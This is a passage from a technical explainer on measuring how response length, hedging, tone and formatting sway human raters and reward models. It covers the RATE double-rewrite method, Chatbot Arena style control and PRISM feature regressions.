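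That figure doesn't measure how well lawyers can judge legal work, because Yang and colleagues deliberately made the quality levels hard to tell apart. Obvious differences would have made the choices trivial. A practising lawyer with over 30 years of experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. Still, "better" here means that the model received a more demanding instruction.

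The better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers can't have just picked the longer document each time, or they would have chosen the better version almost every time. But length could still have swayed them, so Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in a follow-up. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one. If the old version was 400 words shorter than the excellent document, the new one had to be about 400 words longer.

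Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. They chose the excellent document in only 43.7% of them, compared with 70.3% of the original pairs. The 95% interval for this drop of 26.7 points runs from 11 to 41. Because a few people made many judgments each, the margin is about 15 points either way, instead of the 8 it would have been if all the choices had been independent.

Yang and colleagues split the excellent documents' advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that does not:

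before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. The excellent document would therefore win about 57% of the time at equal length, and roughly two thirds of its original advantage is associated with length. The calculation assumes that extra length helps either document equally and that rewriting the weaker one changed only its length. The second assumption is doubtful because a model told to write much more will probably add analysis too, so Yang and colleagues decline to call the 13.3 points a length bias. The lawyers had also read the excellent documents before, which may have affected their second judgments.

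In the original comparisons, the lawyers' success rate did not rise steadily with the difference in word count, which a simple preference for length does not easily explain. The rate was 64% for the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences and 66% for the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have responded to which document was longer rather than to how much longer it was.

A much smaller study separated length from information more cleanly. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, started with short human descriptions of photographs and had GPT-4o-mini make two longer versions of each. The verbose version gave the same information in more words. For example, three girls playing a video game became three girls "who are engaged in the activity of playing a video game together". The composite version combined details from five people's descriptions of the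 same photograph.

Thirty participants chose between pairs of descriptions. When a composite and a verbose description were about equally long, the odds were roughly four to one that they chose the composite. They also preferred composites to the short originals. The experiment shows that people value information when length is equal. It's weaker evidence that length alone has no effect, because the verbose descriptions were also stilted, which may have cancelled out any benefit from looking thorough. Kapur and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have introduced formal, hedging language, though preferences did not vary detectably with readability or how common the words were.

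Length can also affect how confident people are in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants read a short or long explanation of a model's answer and judged how likely the answer was to be correct. Long explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants were judging correctness rather than choosing the answer they preferred, but a rater who thinks the longer answer is more likely to be right has an obvious reason to choose it.

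Raters' opinion of extra material may depend on whether they read it or hear it. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people who read responses with people who heard them. One prompt asked for an interesting fact about fish, and one response gave three facts while the other gave one. Readers rated the longer response higher, by 82 to 48, and listeners rated the shorter one higher, by 91 to 58. This was the largest disagreement among 100 prompts, so it should not be taken as typical.

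### Hedging

Hosking and colleagues' cautious instruction sharply lowered quality ratings, but it also produced many refusals. Later experiments changed only how certainty was expressed, and most of them did not measure preference.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* found that participants had less confidence in answers with less certain wording. Rathi and colleagues gave bilingual participants difficult geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the AI or look the answer up. These participants relied on the AI less when the opening expressed uncertainty, but they were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less information. A hedge's effect on raters may therefore vary with the language they work in.

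People can ignore how confident an answer sounds when they judge whether it is correct. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to right and wrong answers, and had people check that the results read naturally. Human judges' verdicts depended on whether the answers were correct, not on the added phrases. But these judges were asked to assess correctness, and people asked which answer they prefer could also count confidence in an answer's favour.

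People in these experiments never chose between a hedged answer and the same answer without the hedge, so the results don't give a win rate. They do make it plausible that hedged answers get fewer votes, since people trust and use them less.

### Model judges shown the same edits

Many of these studies also had language models judge the edited responses. The edits often shifted the models' judgments in the same direction as people's but by very different amounts, so the models' results can't replace human ones. Swapping the author labels in the experiment by Haverals and Martin shifted 13 models' choices by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people. In *Style Over Substance*, GPT-4's ratings imply that it would choose a correct 100-word answer over one with bad grammar 98% of the time, compared with 61% for crowdworkers.

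Human and model judges differed even more clearly on hedging. Human judges followed correctness, but Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their original form and only 48% when they expressed uncertainty. The acceptance rate of Llama 3 70B, a larger model from the same family, fell only from 95% to 92%.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested how length affects model judges, using two kinds of response pair that would be just as useful with human raters. In one, the longer response was mostly filler. In the other, the longer response was complete and the shorter one was cut off. A judge that responds only to length should pick the longer response in both, while one that responds only to quality should pick it only in the second. Three of the models picked the complete response at least 88% of the time but also favoured the padded one, which suggests that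 they responded to both length and quality.

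## What happens when an edit changes more than its target?

An off-target change is any difference that an edit introduces besides the intended one. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, for instance, they also got many more refusals. Random assignment makes the people who see an edited answer similar, on average, to those who see the original, but it doesn't prevent off-target changes. If raters prefer the edited version, something in the edit caused the preference, though possibly not the feature the researcher meant to change.

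Social scientists have studied the same problem in experiments with political texts. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) considers a study in which people read descriptions of a candidate and the researcher wants to know whether military service matters to them. The researcher can randomise the descriptions but not the feature itself, because a description that mentions military service might also make the candidate sound older or more patriotic. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2021) shows that randomising texts is therefore not enough to identify the effect of one feature, since unmeasured features could be responsible for the result. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the whole edit's effect more precise.

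Write Y(w, s) for the label a response gets when the feature is present (w = 1) or absent (w = 0) and the rest of the text is s. The researcher wants to know

E[Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)],

with the same s on both sides. An experiment that adds the feature to existing responses measures

E[Y(1, s′) − Y(0, s)],

where s′ is the rest of the text after the edit. The two are equal if the edit left the rest alone or if its side effects make no difference to raters on average.

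*Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes a feature's isolated effect from its natural effect, which also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the feature. If texts with false claims also tend to be inflammatory, the natural effect of false claims includes some of the effect of inflammatory language. The effect of an edit can differ from both, because what changes along with the feature depends on the editor's habits.

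### Three ways to make an answer longer

Suppose an assistant answers a cooking question with "Boil the egg for eight minutes." Each of these versions adds ten words:

| What the edit adds | Longer answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | To cook the egg, place it in boiling water and let it boil for eight minutes. |
| A fact | Boil the egg for eight minutes, then cool it in iced water to stop the cooking. |
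| A caveat | Boil the egg for eight minutes, though it may take longer if the egg is large. |

A rater could easily dislike the first, like the second and be indifferent to the third. If an experiment mixes them, its result will be an average that depends on how often the editor chose each kind. The kind of edit mattered a lot in Kapur and colleagues' photograph descriptions, where people strongly preferred added details to padding of about the same length.

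The instructions to the editor partly define what the experiment tests. *VoirDire* (2026) instructs the model to shorten reviews by removing only redundancy and filler, and to keep every fact, number, name and claim. Shortening under that rule tests the effect of padding. If the instruction were just "Make this shorter", the model would decide what to cut. Edits that target something other than length can also have unintended effects. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that rewriting an answer to change its clarity can change its length too.

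### Rewriting a response twice

Language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite, even when given careful instructions. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) proposed a correction for this in *RATE*. They compared three ways of estimating how much a feature affects the score that a reward model gives a response.

Let R(y) be the score of response y. The naive estimate compares existing responses:

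naive = mean R(y) for responses with the feature − mean R(y) for responses without it.

If the responses with the feature also happen to be better written, the naive estimate includes the effect of the better writing.

The single-rewrite estimate compares each response with an edited version of itself. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of y that adds the feature and Re(y, 0) one that removes it. The difference for each response is

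R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) if it does not,

and the estimate is the average over all responses. The trouble is that one side of each comparison has been through the rewriter and the other hasn't.

RATE, the double-rewrite estimate, has the model rewrite its own rewrite to restore the feature's original value. It then leaves the original out of the comparison:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the feature,

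R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

Reber and colleagues illustrate the difference with a feature that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to a review that started with one, so that it began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, then rewrote the result to start with a vowel again. It also corrected the typos in the first rewrite, although nobody had asked it to.

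| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Both versions in this comparison have correct spelling, so the correction no longer affects the result.

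### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a response's features into three groups: the target feature W; features Z, such as the topic, that rewriting never changes; and features ξ, such as spelling, that rewriting may change by accident.

The first assumption is that the accidental features of a rewrite follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the target feature or removing it. Individual rewrites can differ, but the rewriter must be as likely to fix a typo, for example, when adding the feature as when removing it.

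The second is that accidental changes add to the score without interacting with anything else:

R(W, Z, ξ) = A(W, Z) + B(ξ).

Correct spelling, for example, must be worth the same number of points whether or not the feature is present.

For a response that has the feature, the first rewrite has an expected score of A(0, Z) + E[B(ξ)], and the rewrite of that rewrite has an expected score of A(1, Z) + E[B(ξ)]. By the first assumption, E[B(ξ)] is the same in both, so subtracting the first score from the second leaves A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), the effect of the feature. The single-rewrite estimate has an error of B(ξ of the original) − E[B(ξ)], which is −2 in the typo example.

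The cancellation holds on average, so individual pairs can still differ by accident. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, and then to "My ex-girlfriend". Both of the versions that RATE compares therefore include the breakup. GPT-4o made a larger accidental change when it had to make a response sound more positive. The original response asked the user what "task rabbit" meant, but the rewrite explained the service. The score rose by 0.031, and 0.017 of that increase remained after GPT-4o made the explanation negative again. RATE would attribute only the other 0.014 to positive sentiment.

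### How the three estimates performed

Reber and colleagues ran the vowel test on a large set of film reviews, putting typos only in the reviews that started with a vowel. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

In a second test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a text is, and estimated the effect of length on that score, which should be small. They varied the mix of about 9,000 reviews, from one in which length and sentiment were unrelated to one in which every long review was positive and every short one negative. The naive estimate depended heavily on the mix. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted down as the correlation grew. The second rewrite mattered less here than it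 did with the typos.

They also estimated the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model's scores while varying how often helpful responses were complex. The true effect was unknown, but it shouldn't depend on the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate rose with that correlation, and the double-rewrite estimate changed the least.

When Reber and colleagues applied the methods to several leading reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than the RATE estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. They suggest that the supposed bias of reward models towards long answers may be mostly an artefact of naive comparisons. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was developed in response to an earlier model's biases, including its preference for length. The reduction in length bias was smaller by RATE's estimate than by the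 naive one.

Eight randomly chosen forum answers in the paper's appendix suggest how the length effect could shrink. The originals scored between about 0.08 and 0.14. Averaged over the eight, the apparent effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. The four short answers gained 0.029 on average when GPT-4o lengthened them and kept 0.025 of that when it shortened them again. One of them had started without a capital letter, and GPT-4o had cleaned up the prose. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, but in these the reward model seems to have responded mostly to the cleaner prose.

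In one of the same samples, the original answer listed "smaller form factors" among the advantages of solid-state drives without elaborating. GPT-4o explained the point when it lengthened the answer, and the shortened version still included an explanation. If shortened answers often stayed longer than the originals, RATE compared long answers with medium ones, which alone would make the effect of length look smaller. GPT-4o also decided how much of the added text was padding, because its instructions were only to make the answer longer or shorter and change nothing else. The result therefore doesn't rule out a large effect for one particular kind of lengthening.

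### When the errors do not cancel

The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes mistakes in only one direction. For example, a model asked to add detail may invent some, but it can cut detail without inventing anything.

Suppose that accurate detail raises a response's score by 0.3, and that whenever the rewriter adds detail it also introduces an error that lowers the score by 0.2. A detailed response scores 0.3, its plain rewrite scores 0, and the version with detail added back scores 0.1. A plain response scores 0, its detailed rewrite scores 0.1, and the version with the detail removed again scores 0, because the error is removed too. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it gives 0.1 in both cases, a third of the true effect. Comparing the original with a single rewrite gives 0.3 for the detailed originals, which is correct, and 0.1 for the plain ones. Rewriting twice is less accurate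 here because every detailed version in the comparison then contains the error.

Reber and colleagues tested whether estimates changed as they altered the mix of responses. That kind of test would miss this error, because RATE would give 0.1 here for any mix. A better check is to compare each original with its double rewrite, which should have the same value of the target feature. Detailed originals would score 0.3 and their double rewrites 0.1, which would reveal the error. Plain originals would match their double rewrites exactly, so researchers should run the check separately for responses that started with the feature and those that started without it.

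Researchers can also grade the edits and average the grades separately for additions and removals. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini added features to responses and removed them. GPT-5-mini and a second model then graded each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it made the change while preserving everything else. A gap between the two averages would suggest that the first assumption may fail, but it wouldn't prove it, because a low grade could mean that the rewriter only partly removed a feature or that it damaged the rest of the text.

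The second assumption fails if the feature's effect on raters' preferences depends on the accidental changes. Suppose the rewriter turns every response into a bulleted list, and raters mind length less in a list than in prose. RATE would then correctly estimate the effect of length in bulleted lists, which is not what the researcher set out to measure.

### People in place of a reward model

All of these tests used models to score the texts. A reward model gives the same text the same score each time, and scoring thousands of extra rewrites costs little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have 25,000 reviews rewritten twice. Human judgments cost much more and are less consistent. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four annotators judged 100 pairs of corrected texts. They reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs where all three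 model judges had agreed, and on 38% of the pairs where the models had split.

This inconsistency doesn't invalidate the double-rewrite method, since random disagreement averages out, but it means a study needs many more judgments. Raters can compare the two rewrites side by side, which takes no more judgments per response than comparing an original with one rewrite.

If separate groups instead compare each rewrite with a rival answer, polish can distort the result even when both rewrites are equally polished. If polish puts both rewrites well ahead of the rival, the feature has less room to change the win rate. Similarly, a hedge lowers an answer's win rate less against a weak rival than against an equal one.

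People may also react to side effects differently from models. When the annotators in the grammar study agreed on a choice between a correction that rewrote the text and one that did not, they chose the rewrite 83.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model judges. An editor's unrequested polishing could therefore affect human raters more than model judges. Human raters seem less forgiving of changes in meaning than of changes in wording. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026), human raters generally tolerated new words and reordered sentences but strongly penalised subtle factual shifts and unsupported additions. However, those raters were judging how well each rewrite preserved its source, and someone leaving a preference label has no source to compare.

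The way people judge confident writing also gives a reason to doubt that side effects simply add up. Park and colleagues found that people were less likely to report errors in confidently worded explanations. Suppose a rewriter introduces equally serious errors whether it makes a response more confident or more hesitant. Raters would then notice more of the errors in the hesitant version, and that difference would appear in the double-rewrite estimate as a preference for confidence.

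### Checking the edits first

Edits that leave the answer itself unchanged avoid most of these problems. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven kinds of edit. Four of them keep the answer identical and only add a fixed note before or after it, such as a claim that 87% of reviewers found the response unhelpful.

A note about reviewers' opinions might be a legitimate reason to think less of an answer, so Xu and colleagues had three annotators compare 250 answers with and without such notes. On a scale where 3 meant equal quality, the average rating for overall quality was 2.97. Negative notes had lowered the average score from one model judge, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.84 to 4.28 out of 10. This suggests that the model lowered its scores too much. But the annotators saw both versions and could tell that the answer was the same, so their ratings don't show how the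 note would affect someone who saw only one.

Testing most features requires editing the answer, and someone then has to inspect the edited versions. Xu and colleagues had six graduate students compare 500 originals with versions that a model had made wordier or terser, or more scholarly or emotional in tone. Average ratings for factual consistency, coherence, completeness and overall quality were all within 0.06 of the midpoint. The team also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a stated margin, here 0.3 points. Ruling out such a difference is stronger evidence than failing to find one, since a small or careless study could also fail to find one.

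Averages near the midpoint can still hide bad edits. Annotators rated overall quality as worse after the edit in about 6% of individual ratings for wordiness edits and 5% for tone edits. They were also rating the edited version against the original, so they apparently knew which was which. Some edits that would count as preserving quality could clearly affect preference. One emotional rewrite, for a question about a man lying on moss under trees, describes "wretched, damp moss" and a "miserable forest".

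For a stricter check, researchers would hide which version is the edit and what it was meant to change, and ask people to list every difference they notice. Programs can count words, spelling errors and changed names or numbers in every pair. Researchers can reject edits that fail, as *VoirDire* does with limits on length and word overlap, but the criteria must not depend on how raters or models score the responses. Srivastava and colleagues keep the edited pairs that a reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. This is sensible for choosing training examples but would bias an estimate of how much a feature matters.

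Repeating the experiment with a different rewriting model is another useful check, because models differ in the unintended changes they make. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), 13 of 40 abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 gained em dashes, compared with none of 40 rewritten by Llama 4 Maverick. Llama reduced the use of "we" in 28 abstracts and GPT-5 in 7. If an estimated effect changes with the rewriter, side effects are a likely reason, but a stable estimate doesn't rule them out, because both models may make the same unintended changes.

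### Why adjusting afterwards is not enough

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) shows why adding length to the statistical analysis may not correct for an edit that also changed length. The study's 407 participants read an expert recommendation about a fictional city's flood defences and then talked to an AI assistant that argued against it. For some participants, the assistant explained its arguments with references to their job, studies or hobbies. For some, it was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Yazan and colleagues measured how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale.

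Personal references made the neutral assistant about 7.1 points less persuasive, but they also lengthened the average answer from 98 words to 119 and made it easier to read. When Yazan and colleagues controlled for length, the estimated loss shrank to about 4.6 points. Controlling for readability instead reduced it to about 2.5 points, and controlling for both turned it into a gain of 1.6 points. The effect was no longer statistically significant after any of these adjustments.

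Neither length nor readability significantly predicted persuasion in any of the models, so it would be wrong to conclude that they explain the original effect. Almost all long answers contained personal references and almost all short ones did not. The two neutral groups were 21 words apart, while word counts within each group typically varied by only 5 to 9 words. The regression therefore had few answers of equal length to compare, and Yazan and colleagues say that their data can't separate the effect of the references from that of length. If the extra words were part of how the references worked, holding length fixed would also remove some of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

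Controlling for more of the text can make this worse. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, consider adjusting for an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. A detailed embedding also records whether the text has the target feature, so there are no comparable texts with and without it. A crude embedding avoids this problem but misses some of the side effects. Feldman and colleagues try to remove the target feature from the embedding before adjusting. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, instead hide the words that define the feature while a model learns to represent the rest. This suits a feature such as hedging, which a list of words can largely capture, but not length, for which no such list exists.

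Yazan and colleagues learned more from the design of their experiment than from the adjustment. Personal references added 21 words whether the assistant was warm or neutral, but they reduced persuasion only when it was neutral, so the extra length can't explain why their effects differed. Yazan and colleagues recommend that future studies match the length of answers across conditions to find out whether length explains the 7.1 points. Similarly, a study of longer answers could show some raters the padded egg recipe and others the recipe with the extra fact, since both are 16 words long.

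## How does feature regression work, and what has it found?

Feature regression has no off-target changes to worry about, because it predicts people's choices between responses that nobody edited.

### From one comparison to a formula

Suppose response A has 180 words and one factual error, while response B has 120 words and no errors. Only the differences enter the formula: A has 60 more words and one more error. Each difference has a weight, and the σ curve turns the weighted total into a probability:

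P(A preferred) = σ(w₁ × difference in words + w₂ × difference in errors).

With a weight of 0.004 per word and −0.5 per error, the total is 0.004 × 60 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.26, so A should win σ(−0.26), or about 44%, of the time.

As with a reward model, fitting finds the weights that make all the recorded choices together as probable as possible. A single comparison can't determine them. If the rater in this example chose A, the weights above gave that choice a probability of 0.44. A larger weight on length would fit this pair better but might fit thousands of other pairs worse.

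Using differences between the two responses removes some confounders. Both responses answer the same prompt for the same rater, so anything that would raise or lower both scores equally, such as a hard question, cancels out. Researchers can also add a constant to the formula to capture a general tendency to pick the left response.

If A and B had the same number of errors, the 60 extra words would add 0.24 to the total, and A would win 56% of the time instead of 50%. Near an even contest, dividing the added amount by four closely approximates the change in win rate, so 0.24 adds about six percentage points. The win rate changes less when one answer is already well ahead, but the 60 words always multiply A's odds of winning by the same factor, e^0.24, or about 1.27.

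### Comparing weights on different features

A weight of 0.004 is small next to −0.5 because one word is a small unit. Researchers therefore often divide each feature by its standard deviation, which measures how much it typically varies, before fitting the formula. If the difference in word count has a standard deviation of 60 words, the standardised weight on length is 0.004 × 60 = 0.24.

Standardised weights depend on the responses as well as the raters. In a dataset where the standard deviation was 150 words, raters who cared just as much about each word would have a standardised weight of 0.6. Rare features tend to have small standardised weights even when they matter a lot. For example, a flaw that appears in only one of the two responses in 1% of pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A raw weight of −2 would cut the flawed response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 12%,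 but the standardised weight would be only −0.2.

### Accurate predictions from wrong weights

To test a formula, researchers fit it to some of the comparisons and use it to predict the choices in the rest. The share it predicts correctly is its held-out accuracy. If that is clearly better than guessing, the formula has captured a real pattern, but its individual weights may still be wrong.

Suppose raters care only about how many facts an answer contains, and longer answers almost always contain more facts. A regression would predict their choices well whether it put a standardised weight of 0.4 on facts and 0 on length, 0 on facts and 0.4 on length, or 0.2 on each. Held-out accuracy would be about the same in all three cases, so it couldn't show whether raters liked length.

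A regression's weights can be right even when its predictions are often wrong, because people often disagree about the same two responses. If every pair were so close that the better response won only 60% of the time, a perfect formula would predict only 60% of choices correctly, but with enough data its weights could still be very precise.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength β:

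P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right).

The group that ran the site worried that long, heavily formatted answers were winning votes on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) therefore added four features to the formula: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The last three come from Markdown, a simple set of formatting symbols that many models use. The new formula is

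P(left answer wins) = σ(β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature and each γ is its weight. For length, z starts as the difference in length divided by the combined length. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 scores 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 scores 0.33, because 20 extra tokens matter more to a short answer. LMSYS then normalised all the features so that their weights would be comparable.

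LMSYS wanted a fairer ranking, so its main interest was in the strengths β. But the γ weights also estimate how strongly style goes with votes. LMSYS fitted the formula with all four features, with formatting only and with length only:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
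| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalised features have a standard deviation of 1 and the two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win slightly less than 51% of the time.

The table also shows how much a feature's weight can depend on which other features are in the formula. The weight on lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when LMSYS added length to the formula. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so without length in the formula, the weight on lists included some of the association between length and votes. The weight on length hardly changed when LMSYS added formatting.

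Because the formula includes each model's overall strength β, the length weight can't be explained simply by better models writing longer answers and winning because they are better. The weight reflects whether a model does better than usual when its answer is longer than usual compared with its rival's. But a model may write more on a particular question because it has more to explain. LMSYS gave step-by-step reasoning as an example of something that could make an answer both longer and better, and hoped to run randomised trials.

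Adding style to the regression changed some ranks considerably. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest weight, but controlling for length alone would have moved Opus only to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone would have moved it to 8th. How far a model moves depends on both the weights and how its style differs from its rivals'.

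### Tone, emojis and later changes

By 2025, models had become more emotionally expressive, and the site, by then called LMArena, checked whether this was winning votes. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April, LMArena used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of each model's answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. It then added tone and the number of emojis to the earlier features in the regression.

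Length still had the largest weight, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a negative tone −0.043, while emojis had almost none (−0.004). The simple win rates suggest a much larger effect of tone, with very positive answers beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These percentages appear not to control for length or for which models wrote the answers, so they may partly reflect that models with a more positive tone also write better answers.

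Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena, as the site is now called, suggests that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. A single weight on negativity would average those prompts with those where an insult is unwelcome.

Arena now publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it made the plain ranking the default for search in August 2025, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. After Arena began turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through, it noticed that users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the one they had been chatting with. In May 2026, it added features for these two biases, which are unrelated to the text, so that they don't affect the models'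 scores.

### Twelve features and 29,347 ratings

Votes record only which answer won. The PRISM ratings also record by how much, so Chen and colleagues predicted the rating itself:

rating = conversation constant + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + model constant + position constant + error.

Each x is a feature of the response. Statisticians call the constants fixed effects. The conversation constant removes whatever the responses to one prompt have in common, so a generous rater who gives 90, 80 and 70 provides the same information as a stern one who gives 50, 40 and 30. The model constant removes each model's average advantage, much as the strengths do on Arena, and the position constant removes the average advantage of each position on the screen.

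Chen and colleagues computed all 12 features automatically. Length is the logarithm of the word count, so going from 50 words to 100 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Refusal language counts phrases such as "as an AI", and caution markers count words and phrases such as "risk" and "consult a". Relevance measures how similar the embeddings of the response and the prompt are. These are six of the weights, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature within a conversation:

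| Feature | Weight | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 | 4.95 to 6.17 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 | 3.32 to 4.06 |
| Refusal language | −2.14 | −2.53 to −1.75 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 | 1.56 to 2.30 |
| Coherence | 1.58 | 1.15 to 2.01 |
| Caution markers | 0.05 | −0.26 to 0.36 |

The highest and lowest ratings in a conversation were typically 52 points apart, so a one-standard-deviation difference in length corresponded to about a tenth of that range. The model constants explained more of the variation in ratings within conversations than the 12 features combined. The constants and position together explained 19.5% of it, and adding the features raised this to 25.6%.

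The result for caution markers is more informative than the zeros Hosking and colleagues got for rare errors, because the interval is narrow and no penalty pushed the weight towards zero. But the study measured caution with a list of phrases, and an answer can mention risk without being suitably careful. Several of the study's text proxies also matched readers' perceptions only weakly.

The coherence feature subtracts a point for each of three defects: stopping mid-sentence, inventing the next part of the dialogue and repeating phrases. A cap on response length had cut off 12.9% of the responses, while the other two defects each affected less than 2%. The feature's weight of 1.58 probably reflects mostly a dislike of unfinished answers, which current assistants rarely give.

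### Testing the PRISM weights

In later turns of the PRISM conversations, participants compared two answers from the same model. Chen and colleagues used the weights they had estimated from first turns to predict which answer people would prefer, and were right for 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, only a little better than guessing. When they estimated new weights from these pairs, the weights on length, relevance, coherence and refusal language kept the same sign, but the weight on length was 1.84, compared with 5.56 for first turns.

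The drop could have several causes. Answers from different models differ in many ways that the 12 features leave out, and the first-turn weight on length may include some of those differences. People may also have rated two answers from the same model closer together, which would shrink every weight. The four weights did all shrink, by about 50% to 70%.

Chen and colleagues also predicted which of two first-turn responses a person would rate higher, using a formula fitted to other people's ratings. It was right for 65.8% of pairs. A more flexible model that could pick up combinations of features gained another 1.1 points. Both also used information about which model wrote each response, so the 65.8% doesn't measure how well the text features alone predict ratings.

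These weights are averages over different kinds of conversation. In conversations about controversial topics, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. The weight on length also varied from person to person. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, it averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If individual weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal.

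Identifying those people is harder. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated. Participants had held a median of only six conversations, too few to estimate personal weights reliably. Written feedback was more useful. People who used it to ask for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, which is some independent evidence that the weights reflect real tastes.

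### Finding features without choosing them first

Arena chose in advance which features to measure. So did Chen and colleagues, and so did Sharma and colleagues in their regression on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Such a regression can't uncover a preference that nobody thought to include. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead used a neural network to find the features.

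They first converted each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two responses differ, but its individual numbers have no meaning that a person could recognise.

To get interpretable features, Movva and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, without using the preference labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses its input into a list of numbers, most of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the input from that list. Here the list had 32 entries, of which about four were non-zero for a typical pair. Because so few entries can be used for each pair, training pushes the network towards features that capture common differences between responses. An entry is positive if response A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if neither stands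 out.

To name each feature, Movva and colleagues gave GPT-5 five pairs with high values and had it describe what set the responses apart. They repeated this with different examples to get five candidate descriptions. They then gave each description to a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which judged from the description alone which response in each of 300 new pairs had more of the feature. They kept the description that led to the judgments that best matched the network's values, and dropped the feature if even the best match could have been due to chance.

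Only then did they bring in the labels, with a separate regression for each feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count).

Fitting a separate regression for each feature controls for length but not for the other 31 features. If two features usually occur together, each one's weight can include part of the other's influence. When Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features of each of five datasets into one regression per dataset, 47 of the 50 still predicted choices. Each of those 47 therefore adds predictive information beyond the other nine in its regression, though its weight may differ from that in the separate regression.

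### Preferences in five datasets

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. The datasets included Arena votes, PRISM, HH-RLHF (an early Anthropic dataset), Community Alignment (a recent dataset about values), and Reddit comments, with upvotes in place of labels.

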